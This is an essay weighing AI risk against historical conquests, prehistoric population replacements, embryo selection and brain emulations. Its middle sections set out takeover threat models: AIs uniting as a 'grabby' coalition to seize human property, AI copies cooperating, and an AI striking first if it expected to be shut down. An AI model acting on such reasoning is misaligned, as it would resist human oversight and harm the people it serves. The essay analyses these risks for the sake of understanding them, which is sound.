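Nobody counted the population of the Americas in 1492. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) combined 119 published estimates for seven regions, based on tribute records, army sizes, archaeological sites and later censuses. They added up every possible combination of the regional figures and took the median total, 60.5 million people. Half of the totals fell between 44.8 and 78.2 million. For 1600 they used six million, the median of the published estimates. These figures imply that the population fell by 54.5 million, or 90%.

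Their range of 87% to 92% for the loss reflects only the uncertainty about the population in 1492. If the later population was 14.4 million, the highest published estimate, the loss was about 76%. They also included every earlier study without judging its quality. The fall of 54.5 million in population partly reflects lower birth rates. *European colonisation of the Americas might have caused global cooling* (2019), a summary by the same researchers for the World Economic Forum, puts the number of deaths at 56 million, about a tenth of everyone then alive.

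The toll was so high because many diseases arrived one after another. A disease often killed about 30% of a population that had never been exposed to it, and the first smallpox epidemic in Mexico, in 1520, killed an estimated 30% to 50%. If eight diseases each kill 30% of the people left by the one before, only about 6% (0.7⁸) survive them all. Koch and colleagues regard epidemics as the main cause of death, but they think that war, slavery, forced resettlement and hunger made the epidemics deadlier. Starving people with nobody to nurse them are more likely to die of measles. We therefore can't limit the conquerors' blame to the deaths that disease didn't cause.

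### Replacement in prehistoric Europe

Spain ended up ruling the survivors. In parts of prehistoric Europe, newcomers arrived and the earlier inhabitants left hardly any descendants.

*100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) analysed DNA from 100 skeletons covering about 7,300 years. Hunter-gatherers lived in Denmark for thousands of years with little change in ancestry. About 5,900 years ago, farmers whose ancestry went back to Anatolia arrived and largely replaced them. About 1,000 years later, people with ancestry from the steppe north of the Black Sea largely replaced the farmers. The local farmers contributed between 3% and 18% of the later population's ancestry. A few individuals adopted the newcomers' way of life, such as one man with hunter-gatherer ancestry who ate a farmer's diet and was buried with a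 farmer's grave goods.

Something similar happened in Britain after about 2500 BC. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) estimates that migrants from around the lower Rhine and Meuse replaced 90–100% of the ancestry of Britain's earlier farmers, who had built Stonehenge. The migrants went on using the farmers' monuments.

We can't tell from DNA whether the newcomers killed anybody. If they started as 10% of the population, didn't intermarry with the locals, and grew 1% a year faster because they had more food or less disease, they would make up about 94% of the population after 500 years, even without any fighting. In *The return of the Beaker Folk?*, Armit and Reich (2021) propose two hypotheses for Britain, Beaker Colonisation and Steppe Drift. Olalde and colleagues say the trigger for the migration is still unknown.

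For Denmark, Allentoft and colleagues point to archaeological evidence of violence around the second replacement, and to plague and falling populations that may have weakened the farmers beforehand. Farmers sometimes also replaced other farmers. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* describes a tomb whose builders and first users were largely replaced by farmers from southern France and Iberia. This happened around the time of a wider population decline, so the newcomers may have moved into land that was already emptying.

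The wetlands of the lower Rhine and Meuse were an exception, where hunter-gatherer ancestry stayed at around 50% for about 3,000 years longer than in most of Europe. The men Olalde and colleagues tested from these communities had male lineages typical of hunter-gatherers, while most of the female lineages came from farmers, so the locals were apparently taking in farming women. These communities probably lasted because full-scale farming worked badly in the marshes, while fishing and hunting worked well. *Ancient DNA at the edge of the world* reports that in Orkney, too, male lineages from the earlier farmers survived a large replacement of the rest of the population's ancestry. So a more numerous or better-equipped group doesn't always replace its neighbours, and local conditions can protect people for thousands of years.

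### Neanderthals

People who worry about AI sometimes mention the Neanderthals, who lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. Modern humans spread through Europe about 45,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals disappeared around 40,000 years ago. Researchers disagree about the cause, so the case doesn't establish that a cleverer relative wiped them out.

*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) sorts explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance into four groups, more than one of which could be true. The Neanderthals may have been too few and too scattered to last, even without modern humans. The climate, or diseases that modern humans brought, may have killed them. Modern humans may have outcompeted them for food and territory through better hunting, a broader diet or larger social networks.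 Or the two populations may have interbred until the smaller one was absorbed into the larger.

Amadei and colleagues argue that interbreeding alone could have caused the Neanderthals' disappearance. In their model, neither group has any advantage, but modern humans from a much larger population keep joining small Neanderthal bands. As a simplified example, if newcomers supply 1% of the parents in each generation, the Neanderthal share of the genes after *n* generations is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to about 2% after 400 generations, or 10,000 years. In their own model, the process takes between 10,000 and 30,000 years. Interbreeding is therefore a possible explanation, but even 10,000 years requires contact to have begun well before the main spread of modern humans into Europe.

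Other recent work suggests that the Neanderthals were in trouble even without modern humans. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all late European Neanderthals belonged to one maternal line, which had spread after a severe contraction. Their effective population, a measure of how many individuals contribute to the next generation, then fell sharply between about 44,500 and 42,000 years ago. These results rest on DNA that passes only through mothers. The timing fits both a changing climate and the arrival of modern humans. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (Shao, Klein and colleagues, 2025) simulated Spain and Portugal. In the simulation, Neanderthals were already declining in coastal refuges when modern humans came, with perhaps 2% to 6% mixing between the groups.

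*Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* notes that nobody has substantiated the idea of direct fighting between Neanderthals and modern humans, but that two species that live in the same way usually can't share a territory forever. The Neanderthals are therefore a better precedent for a small, fragile population that disappeared after a more numerous one arrived, without anyone necessarily intending it, than for a massacre.

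### What being human did and didn't prevent

Cortés and the Aztecs both came from societies with priests, nobles and kings, where people loved their children and admired courage. Both would have recognized the moral rules that Curry and colleagues found, but those rules didn't protect outsiders. A stronger party that wants ordinary things, such as wealth and status, can ruin a weaker one whose fate it doesn't care much about, so the worry about AI doesn't require a mind with bizarre goals.

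This supports Hanson's case that the danger isn't specific to machines, but it gives less support to his view that people can live safely beside successors only somewhat more powerful than themselves. Spain conquered the Aztecs even though the gap in power between them was small compared with the one most people expect between humans and advanced AI, and armoured Spaniards could still be killed. Neighbouring generations have usually coped with a difference in power, but family and law also bound them together.

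The people Spain conquered in the Americas had at least some advocates among their conquerors, who could recognise their suffering because it was like their own. The priest Bartolomé de las Casas had watched the conquest of the Caribbean since 1502, and in 1542 he wrote an account of Spanish massacres in Cuba, Mexico and Peru, which Winter discusses in *Conquest*. The Spanish crown issued laws that year to limit forced labour, but they did too little, and colonists in Peru revolted against them. We can't count on an AI with unfamiliar values to advocate for humans as Las Casas did for the conquered.

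Many of the conquered peoples also survived. Millions of people still speak Quechua, the main language of the Inca empire, and more than a million speak Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. The Spaniards had reasons to keep them alive, because they needed workers for the fields and mines, and they couldn't have stopped the epidemics. The American conquests are strong evidence that a modest advantage can be enough for one people to take away another's independence, but much less direct evidence that the stronger side will exterminate the weaker.

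### Rival or descendant

Hanson thinks the comparison between AI and Cortés fails because the Aztecs hadn't raised Cortés or taught him anything. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an article for Quillette, he says that people have begun to compare future AI to an invasion by hostile aliens, even though human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants".

He reaches this conclusion by redefining genes as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants. For billions of years these were mostly in DNA, but he thinks that for at least the last 10,000 years most human "genes" have been cultural. AIs will carry these "genes" too, because we are now giving them our tendencies to value things like laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty, and they will tend to pass these on to the AIs they help build. Natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants,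 even very strange ones, so an instinct to fight AIs would be an evolutionary mistake.

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) replies that this confuses two kinds of inheritance. AIs may inherit memes, the ideas and habits that people copy from one another, but they won't inherit our DNA unless somebody works hard to preserve it. A person carries several lineages, each with its own interests. If machines inherit the culture and the DNA line dies out, one lineage has lost to another, and resisting that loss is not an evolutionary mistake. The post adds that under Hanson's definition, the bacteria that leave our gut would also count as our descendants, and nobody thinks natural selection gives us a reason to favour them.

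The reply is right about biological evolution. Hanson can say that he means cultural evolution, but then he can't appeal to the authority of biological evolution, which gave us our feelings about children. Conquest also shows that people care about both kinds of inheritance. A woman in colonial Mexico might have had grandchildren who carried her DNA but spoke Spanish and knew nothing of her gods. She could reasonably have grieved that so little of her culture survived in them. An AI would carry some of our culture, but we could reasonably grieve that it had none of our DNA.

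Hanson also draws an analogy with stopping people from leaving Earth because space is bigger and its inhabitants might one day dominate or even kill everyone on Earth. He thinks this would be a mistake, because no space people exist yet and both groups would be our descendants. He accepts some hostility from people who expect their own descendants to be badly suited to space. In the case of AI, this exception covers everyone, since nobody's biological descendants will be AIs. He also grants that once both groups exist, it might make sense to promote your own side.

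His argument also concerns whether we should mind if AIs replace us, not whether they will harm us. A parent may be glad to see a child do better than they did, but that gives the child no reason to spare the parent. Kinship also doesn't guarantee safety among people competing for power. Atahualpa fought the civil war against his half-brother Huáscar, and Atahualpa's men killed Huáscar. Calling AIs our children describes where they came from, but we can't tell whether they would treat us as parents or as obstacles without knowing what they want.

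### Whether AIs would act as one side

Conquest requires a group that acts together. Hanson doubts that AIs would unite against humans, and the commenter on Carlsmith's essay who compared AIs to smart people expected future conflicts to split along lines other than humans versus AIs. Many stories of AI takeover assume that all the AIs will be on the same side.

Smart people have good reasons not to unite. They love people who aren't especially clever, and they belong to different families, companies and countries. They would also have trouble agreeing on who counts as smart, and they need everyone else to grow food and fix the roads.

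Hanson adds an economic argument in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, also for Quillette. Any coalition that thinks it has a temporary majority of force could rob everyone else, in what he calls a "grabby" revolution. He thinks working adults don't do this to the retired partly because they fear that a first grab would make a second one, against them, easier. Joining is worthwhile only when a member's gain exceeds their expected loss from a later grab.

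This deterrent is weaker if the members trust that the next grab won't reach them. Workers know they will be old one day, but no AI will become a human. The border between AIs and humans is also easy to see, so AIs might stop there without much risk of a further split. Even if a second grab comes, it may not help the first victims. The Spaniards in Peru fought over the spoils, and a rival's followers killed Pizarro in 1541, but the Incas didn't get their empire back.

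Copies of an AI could also cooperate more easily than clever humans do. If a system's goal is a particular outcome in the world, all its copies share that goal and have little reason to fight. If each copy's goal is to get resources for itself, the copies may compete as people do. Whether the copies act together therefore depends on what kind of goal training gives them and on whether they stay loyal to different owners. AIs from different companies would have less in common, but they might still make deals.

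Kokotajlo was struck by how much the conquerors fought each other while they were winning, and he asks why no local ruler won by playing one group of Spaniards off against another. At least one ruler, Manco Inca, had the chance when he gave refuge to Spaniards from the losing side of their civil war, but they murdered him. Spain and Portugal were also rivals, yet in 1494 they signed a treaty dividing the lands beyond Europe between them without consulting anyone who lived there. Competition among the strong helps the weak only if some of the strong reliably side with the weak, and for AI this means that some of the systems have to be aligned.

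Hanson advises against enslaving any AI that could plausibly resent it, which would remove one reason for AIs to unite. Because AIs can multiply easily, he expects their wages to fall close to the cost of running them, so owning an AI would be worth little more than hiring a free one. People could therefore free their AIs at little cost and live on other property. This advice is sensible, since Cortés drew most of his army from peoples who resented Aztec rule. But the Spaniards themselves had no grievance against the Aztecs when they landed, and a grabby coalition would take the property Hanson wants humans to live on.

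## Genetically altered humans as successors

Some scholars fear that once parents can alter the genes their children inherit, a conflict like the one between Cortés and the Aztecs could break out between ordinary people and their own descendants. Although these descendants would be biological, the reasons for fearing them are close to the reasons for fearing AI.

### A treaty against posthumans

*Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) proposed a treaty, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. Countries that joined would have to stop anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo deliberately changed in a way its descendants would inherit. They could not opt out of any part of the treaty.

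Part of Annas and colleagues' case is medical. Most attempts to clone animals fail, many cloned animals suffer, and changing one gene can have unpredictable effects on others. They also argue that if the experiments worked, people who could clone a child would then try to make a better one, and that success would eventually produce a new species or subspecies, the "posthuman". Posthumans would probably see ordinary people as savages, "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary people might foresee this and try to kill the posthumans first. Because of this "predictable potential for genocide", Annas and colleagues describe such experiments as potential weapons of mass destruction. They think only a body representing everyone on Earth could rightly permit the experiments.

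Much of this could come from an essay on AI risk, but comparing it with the five premises of the AI case shows some large differences.

Both arguments depend on a successor with greater capacity. Annas and colleagues don't estimate how much greater, and this is a serious gap because a few extra IQ points wouldn't enable anyone to enslave the rest of humanity.

Their posthumans also have a familiar human failing: they despise people they consider inferior, as the conquerors of the Americas often did. Laws and education have had some success against such contempt, but an AI could use up the resources people need without feeling it.

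The fear of a first strike doesn't depend on values. If each side thinks the other may attack, each has a reason to attack first, even if both would prefer peace. An AI with fairly modest goals could be in the same position if it expected people to shut it down. This part of the argument adds to the case for AI risk and supports Hanson's advice against giving AIs reasons to resent us.

Altered people would live alongside ordinary ones, as AIs do, but they would start out as babies and be raised by ordinary parents for two decades. As adults, they would probably still want friends, customers and spouses from the rest of the population. If they have children with ordinary people, the altered genes will spread through the population and no separate group will form, contrary to the prediction of a new species.

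Correcting a mistake would be difficult, because nobody can remove a gene from thousands of descendants who have already inherited it. But society could stop making new alterations. The altered people would be subject to law enforcement, would age and die, and could not make a thousand adult copies of themselves overnight.

### What defenders of enhancement reply

Some of the replies that Annas and colleagues report are about whether a ban could work. The molecular biologist Lee Silver argued that parents would want to give their children an advantage and that the market would supply it, whatever anyone thought. He also expected humanity to split into the "GenRich" and the "naturals". Gregory Stock, who favoured redesigning humans, argued that a treaty would be unenforceable because every country could profit by breaking it. People make the same objection to treaties on AI.

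*Moral reasons to edit the human genome* gives a better answer to the fear of a new species. It defends raising intelligence with gene variants that people already carry. Parents could use these variants to change a child's genetic predisposition to high intelligence from low to high. The child would still be someone who could have been born without any intervention. Very intelligent people already live among us and haven't gone to war with everyone else, so higher intelligence within the human range isn't enough to cause the conflict that Annas and colleagues describe. This reply doesn't cover changes that go far beyond the existing range.

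Other defenders think parents may have a duty to use the technology. In *The Ethics of Genetic Cognitive Enhancement*, De Araujo (2020) quotes the philosopher Anthony Kenny's view that when we gain the power to remove an evil, we become more responsible for leaving it in place. He also cites John Rawls, who thought that people choosing the rules of a just society would want their descendants to have the best genetic endowment. Rawls's theory would also require the advantages of the gifted to benefit the less fortunate.

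De Araujo points out that if parents make the choice, some may enhance their children only because other parents do, fearing that an unenhanced child would lose out on university places and jobs. AI companies and governments can feel the same kind of pressure, so people with ordinary values can end up with a technology that most of the people involved would rather have done without.

### How much smarter?

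The proposed treaty covers editing, but clinics can already influence a child's genes by choosing among embryos. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors usually create several embryos and transfer only one or two. They can test the embryos and choose one using a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait.

In a simulation of ten million couples, Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated how much this could raise intelligence. Choosing the best of ten embryos gave an average gain of 11.5 IQ points over choosing one at random, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their work. The figure is easy to reconstruct. If *s* is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos, the best of ten will on average be about 1.54*s* above their mean. Shulman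 and Bostrom set *s* at 7.5 points, and

1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5.

That assumes a test able to detect all of this variation, which nobody had. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used a real score that explained only 4.3% of the variation in IQ. It simulated embryos by combining the genomes of existing adults, and found a gain of about three points from choosing among ten embryos, or 2.5 from choosing among the five that a typical round of IVF yields.

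The gain grows slowly with the number of embryos, roughly as the square root of its logarithm, so choosing from 1,000 gives only about 1.7 times the gain of choosing from ten. A better score helps more, because the gain grows with the square root of the variation the score explains. A score that explained four times as much variation would double the gain to six points.

Even then, any particular child could turn out very differently from the prediction. In one of Karavani and colleagues' examples, the score explains 15% of the variation in IQ and the parents are average. The chosen child has an expected IQ of about 106, but the 95% range runs from 88 to 125, and the child has about a one-in-four chance of being below average.

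Scores have improved since then. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested a new one on 5,378 pairs of siblings. Comparing siblings matters because scores for intelligence also reflect differences between families, such as how educated the parents are, and these differences don't help in choosing between embryos from the same couple. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* describes the effects of such differences as especially strong for cognitive and educational traits.

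Within families, the new score had an association of about 0.45 with general ability, after correcting for errors in the short tests used to measure that ability. The variance of scores among siblings is about half that in the whole population, so *s* is roughly 15 × 0.45/√2, or 4.8 points. The gain would then be about seven points when choosing from ten embryos and five or six when choosing from five. Without the correction, the gain from ten would be a little under six.

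The score is part of a commercial product whose makers haven't published the full method, although they found similar patterns with a score built from public data. It also predicts less well for people without European ancestry, and its effect among African Americans is about 66% as large. Still, the result is in line with other recent estimates. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical analysis, puts the upper bound at about six points from ten embryos. *How to Make Superbabies*, which is far more enthusiastic, also estimates six points from ten embryos, and only 11.5 from 200.

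An extra seven IQ points would be worth having for many people, but it wouldn't create a new species. If every couple's children gained that much and the spread of IQ stayed the same, the share of people above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 180. If only 2% of couples' children did, the share would hardly change. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, with larger effects building up over several generations.

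They expected much bigger changes from iterated embryo selection, which fits several generations of selection into a few years. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Each round would take six months or less. The resulting children would be less closely related to the people raising them, and the laboratory would need many donors to avoid inbreeding.

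Nobody can do this yet with human cells. De Araujo reports that Japanese researchers bred healthy mice in 2016 from eggs made from skin cells, but making human eggs and sperm from stem cells remains the main technical obstacle, according to *Iterated embryo selection*. Editing many genes at once is another possible route. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* describes several methods, which its author considers feasible within two decades, for producing people with heavily modified genomes. Jonathan Anomaly of the embryo-testing company Herasight is more cautious, saying in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that such editing may be "quite a few years away".

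### Decades against months

Leading AI companies release new models every few months. At two releases a year, a company would release 50 models in a human generation of 25 years. Iterated embryo selection could complete rounds at about the same pace, but the resulting child would still have to grow up. An embryo chosen in 2026 wouldn't become a working adult until the late 2040s.

Genetically altered humans differ from AI in number as much as in speed. Each selected embryo produces at most one or two people, after a pregnancy and a long childhood, whereas a company can copy an AI model as soon as it has the computers to run it. Even if altered humans had the same abilities as some AI, they would gain power far more slowly because there would be so few of them.

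Slow growth gives parents and governments time to notice problems, but some problems would take just as long to appear. If an edit caused a disease at age 50, carriers could have children and even grandchildren before anyone knew. AI developers can learn from mistakes much faster when the mistakes are visible. The slow spread of altered genes mainly protects against a sudden seizure of power, the danger Annas and colleagues describe.

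### What governments and companies have done

The treaty that Annas and colleagues wanted doesn't exist. France and Germany had proposed a narrower UN treaty against human cloning, but in November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend work on it for two years, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations*. In 2005 the UN adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

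By 2020, more than 50 countries prohibited heritable editing by law, according to the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020). Of these, 29 had ratified the Oviedo Convention, a binding European treaty on medicine and human rights.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them immune to HIV. Their father had the virus, but de Araujo notes that doctors can already prevent infection in such cases by washing the sperm. The edit was therefore an attempt at enhancement. Scientists around the world condemned it. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

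According to de Araujo, however, most critics objected mainly that editing was still too unreliable and might harm the girls and their descendants. Many articles didn't mention the enhancement. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists called in the journal *Nature* for a global moratorium, and in May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for one lasting ten years. If editing becomes safe, much of this opposition may disappear, whether or not anyone has answered the argument about posthumans.

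Companies are now trying to make embryo editing safe. Preventive, an American startup, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million for research on it. In September 2026 another startup, Origin Genomics in New York, was using cells to test its method for repairing defective genes, according to Stein's (2026) NPR report, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*. Its founder, Cathy Tie, hopes to show that the benefits of removing disease-causing genes outweigh the risks. Since 2015 the US Congress has used spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would create edited babies.

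Embryo selection has spread further. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) notes that companies already offer it to parents who want an "intelligent" child, and urges policymakers to consider banning it, perhaps with later exceptions for serious diseases. Some countries, including the UK, France and Australia, limit embryo selection to avoiding disease (Munday and Savulescu, 2021, *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction*). Elsewhere, companies may face few checks on their claims. Live Science (2026) reported that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before clinics use it, and that misleading advertising rarely has consequences.

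Surveys have found that only 13% to 28% of the public approves of selecting embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with attitudes to IVF before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, after which approval rose sharply. Hanson regards the rejection of human genetic engineering as another example of people voting against a future once they see it vividly. He may be partly right, but the risk of injuring a child is a good reason for caution apart from any fear of the future.

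Stock's prediction that countries would rush to break a ban hasn't come true yet. Nobody is known to have followed He Jiankui's example, though the tools are widely available. But a country that allowed editing would gain little for decades, while a country that builds better AI can profit within months. The restraint on editing babies is therefore only modest evidence that an AI treaty would hold.

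### Fear of AI and hope for smarter humans

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, but they favour making humans smarter. They hope that more intelligent people would have a better chance of solving alignment. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), has long been interested in the idea. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), which announced Shulman and Bostrom's work, credits the institute with first describing iterated embryo selection in 2009.

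MIRI was less sure then that smarter humans would help. A smarter humanity might be wiser and more likely to build AI safely. It might also build dangerous AI sooner, because many people can work in parallel on making AI powerful, while the work of making it safe may be harder to divide up. Children take so long to grow up that the plan can hardly work without a long pause in AI development, which Yudkowsky and Soares ask for.

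Hanson's argument makes Yudkowsky and Soares's position look odd. A child chosen for extreme intelligence would be more capable than we are, and nobody can guarantee what that child would want. If Yudkowsky is right that slightly wrong values could make the future almost worthless, he should worry about very clever humans too. One explanation is that he and Soares are biased towards biological beings and hold humans to a lower standard than machines.

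The other explanation is that people care about where a successor's values come from. A child selected for intelligence still has a human brain, built from human genes, and grows up among people. Selection changes how well that brain works but preserves most of what makes people love their friends or enjoy music. On this view, people can consistently welcome genetically altered humans and fear AI, because they expect only the altered humans to have roughly human values.

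These explanations predict different reactions to unusual cases. People biased towards flesh would stay calm about a heavily engineered human, however different its brain was from ours, but would fear a faithful copy of a human mind running on a computer. People who care about where values come from would have the opposite reactions. In 2013, MIRI named brain emulation as the one other technology that might raise human intelligence enough to matter for AI safety. This counts against a simple bias towards flesh, though Muehlhauser and Salamon, who also worked at MIRI, were wary of emulations.

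Research on siblings can test whether intelligence rises without changing much else. In the 2026 study, the sibling with the higher score tended to get more education and a better job and to have a lower risk of heart disease and diabetes, and the study found no substantial harmful side effects. It didn't measure cruelty, honesty or the desire for power, and it covered only ordinary variation. A follow-up study could measure those traits in the same families. If siblings with higher scores cared just as much about other people, that would support selection within the normal range, but it would be weak evidence about someone many rounds of selection beyond it.

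If AI systems kept to human values in unfamiliar situations as reliably as children do, people who worry about the origin of values should fear them less. If those people remained just as afraid, Hanson's suspicion would look much more reasonable.

Human values aren't enough to make a successor safe, however, since Cortés had human values and still conquered the Aztecs. Support for smarter humans also makes sense because they would be few, slow to grow up and dependent on the rest of us. So the case of a modestly enhanced child doesn't show how much of our safety comes from human values and how much from these limits. To separate the two, we would need to consider a mind with human values that could think and multiply as fast as a machine.

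## Brain emulations as successors

A brain emulation, or em, would combine a human mind with a machine's speed and ease of copying. People can call a successor artificial because of its material or because of its origin. An em would be artificial only in the first sense, since it would run on computer chips but get its values from a person who grew up among other people. If ems would still endanger everyone else, the reason can't be that their minds are alien.

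### How to make an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulations from simulations. A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on somebody's diary would be a simulation. If you asked it about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

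To make an emulation, researchers would record neurons firing in living brains to learn how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs. They would also map the wiring of a particular brain, which destroys the brain. They fix it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The researchers would turn the map into a computer model, adjust it until its activity matched the recordings, and connect it to a real or virtual body.

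Emulating a brain doesn't require a theory of how it thinks. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson explained this to the science writer John Horgan by comparing a brain to an old computer program. An engineer can run the program on a new machine by making that machine imitate the old one, without knowing how the program works.

### Where the work stands in 2026

In September 2026, a team led by the Janelia Research Campus published the complete wiring of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. With over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, it is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many. The largest piece of human brain imaged in this much detail is about one cubic millimetre, and as of 2025 people had fully checked only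 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

The cost of mapping a nervous system has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first map of a worm's, published in 1986, to about $100 per neuron for recent maps of small animals, according to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026). To map a human brain for a billion dollars, researchers would have to get the cost down to about one cent per neuron.

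A wiring map also leaves out much of what a working model needs. It gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not how strong they are or how long a signal takes to cross them, as Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. Researchers have to get these strengths and delays from recordings, which are scarce. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover half of them for a few minutes.

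In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and released a video of a virtual fly walking, feeding and grooming. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, the company ran a simplified model of the fly's brain and used the activity of a few hand-picked neurons to trigger a separate model of the body that could already walk and groom. A short script that made the body groom when dusty and eat when it found sugar would have produced much the same video. About two weeks later, researchers at the University of Washington reported that they had trained a model of a worm's nervous system to make a simulated fly's body walk, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence that anyone has copied a mind. Hanson, who advises Eon, reposted another adviser's complaint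 about the announcement.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs, the chips that also run AI. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of natural speed. The researchers had guessed the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, so the simulation tested computing power and did not reproduce anyone's mind.

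In Schons's optimistic estimate, a convincing mouse emulation arrives in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, though the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer. The first human emulation would probably combine data from many brains, so it wouldn't be a copy of anyone in particular.

### Hanson's age of em

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that brain emulation eventually works, and uses standard economics to predict what happens once emulations ("ems") are cheap enough to replace people in almost every job.

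If a skilled em can earn $100 an hour and its hardware rents for $1, another copy would bring in a profit of $99 an hour. People therefore keep making copies until competition lowers wages to the cost of the hardware, which is just enough to keep an em running. Economies today grow slowly partly because it takes 20 years to raise a skilled worker, however quickly factories can build machines. Without that limit, the economy could double every few weeks or months.

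Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred unusually productive people. He expects a typical em to think roughly a thousand times as fast as a human, so it would experience about a thousand years in one calendar year. The age of ems might last only a year or two before something else replaced it.

This forecast now looks less likely than it did in 2016. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) estimates that one em would need about 20,000 of today's high-end AI chips, mostly to hold the state of its synapses in memory, and that renting them would cost about $40,000 an hour. The em would run at most about five times as fast as a person, and its work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as a senior professional's. A detailed model has to update every neuron about 10,000 times per second of experience, so at a thousand times human speed, each update would have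 to finish in a tenth of a microsecond. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so a warehouse full of chips couldn't do it.

Better hardware might solve these problems, but AI that can do most human work will probably arrive first and do that work more cheaply. The em economy is still a useful thought experiment because the minds in it stay human while nearly everything else changes.

### What goes wrong among human minds

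Ordinary people would lose their jobs almost immediately, because no human can live on a wage as low as the cost of running a computer. Hanson thinks they could live off property instead, as he also thinks they could with AI. If the economy doubled every month, $1,000 growing at the same rate would become about $4 million in a year. Someone with no savings could starve within months unless a government acted unusually fast.

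The people with savings would depend on ems continuing to respect their property. For an em running at a thousand times human speed, two calendar years would be 2,000 years of politics, and few legal arrangements have lasted that long. Many of the first ems would have living parents and children whom they loved, but if the ems were copied from only a few hundred people, those families would include a tiny part of humanity.

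Ems would also change through selection, which could work much faster among copies than among people. Even if only one person in a million were willing to work every waking hour and be deleted when no longer useful, copies of that person could make up the entire workforce. The resulting population could be very strange even if nobody had edited any of the emulated minds.

Editing ems would add to this. Suppose an alteration made ems 5% more productive but took away their interest in music. If wages only just cover the cost of hardware, the altered ems could bid up hardware rents until unaltered ems couldn't afford to run. Even if everyone preferred that nobody adopt the alteration, those who refused it would disappear. Bostrom has warned that such competition could remove happiness and humour from the future.

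Experience alone could change ems too. Human biology may limit how far values drift, and an unedited em would keep those limits because it would have the same brain structure. Hanson told Horgan that ems would inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans, so they would mostly want the same range of things people do. That gives some protection, since tangled code is hard to edit. But a society can change its religion and laws several times in a thousand years, and a person who was 70 when the ems arrived might live to see all of it.

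### Copies that act as one

Carl Shulman thought that competition would favour ems who cared little about their own survival. His paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) defines a superorganism as a group of related ems ready to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims.

Such ems would be very productive. Their managers could save an em's state when it was rested and alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold, because every job would get a worker at their best. Managers could also try different ways of training thousands of copies, keep the most successful and delete the rest. Most people would try to escape this, but some might accept it. One could see being deleted after an hour's work, while an earlier copy carries on, as losing an hour's memory. In a survey that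 Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives a machine that destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

A government could use the same method to produce loyal soldiers and police. It could test copies of one em in staged situations until it was confident of that em's motives, then make millions more. By replacing each copy with a fresh one after a short time, it could keep experience from changing their minds. Shulman points out that a government could use these copies to enforce a liberal constitution or to create a permanent tyranny.

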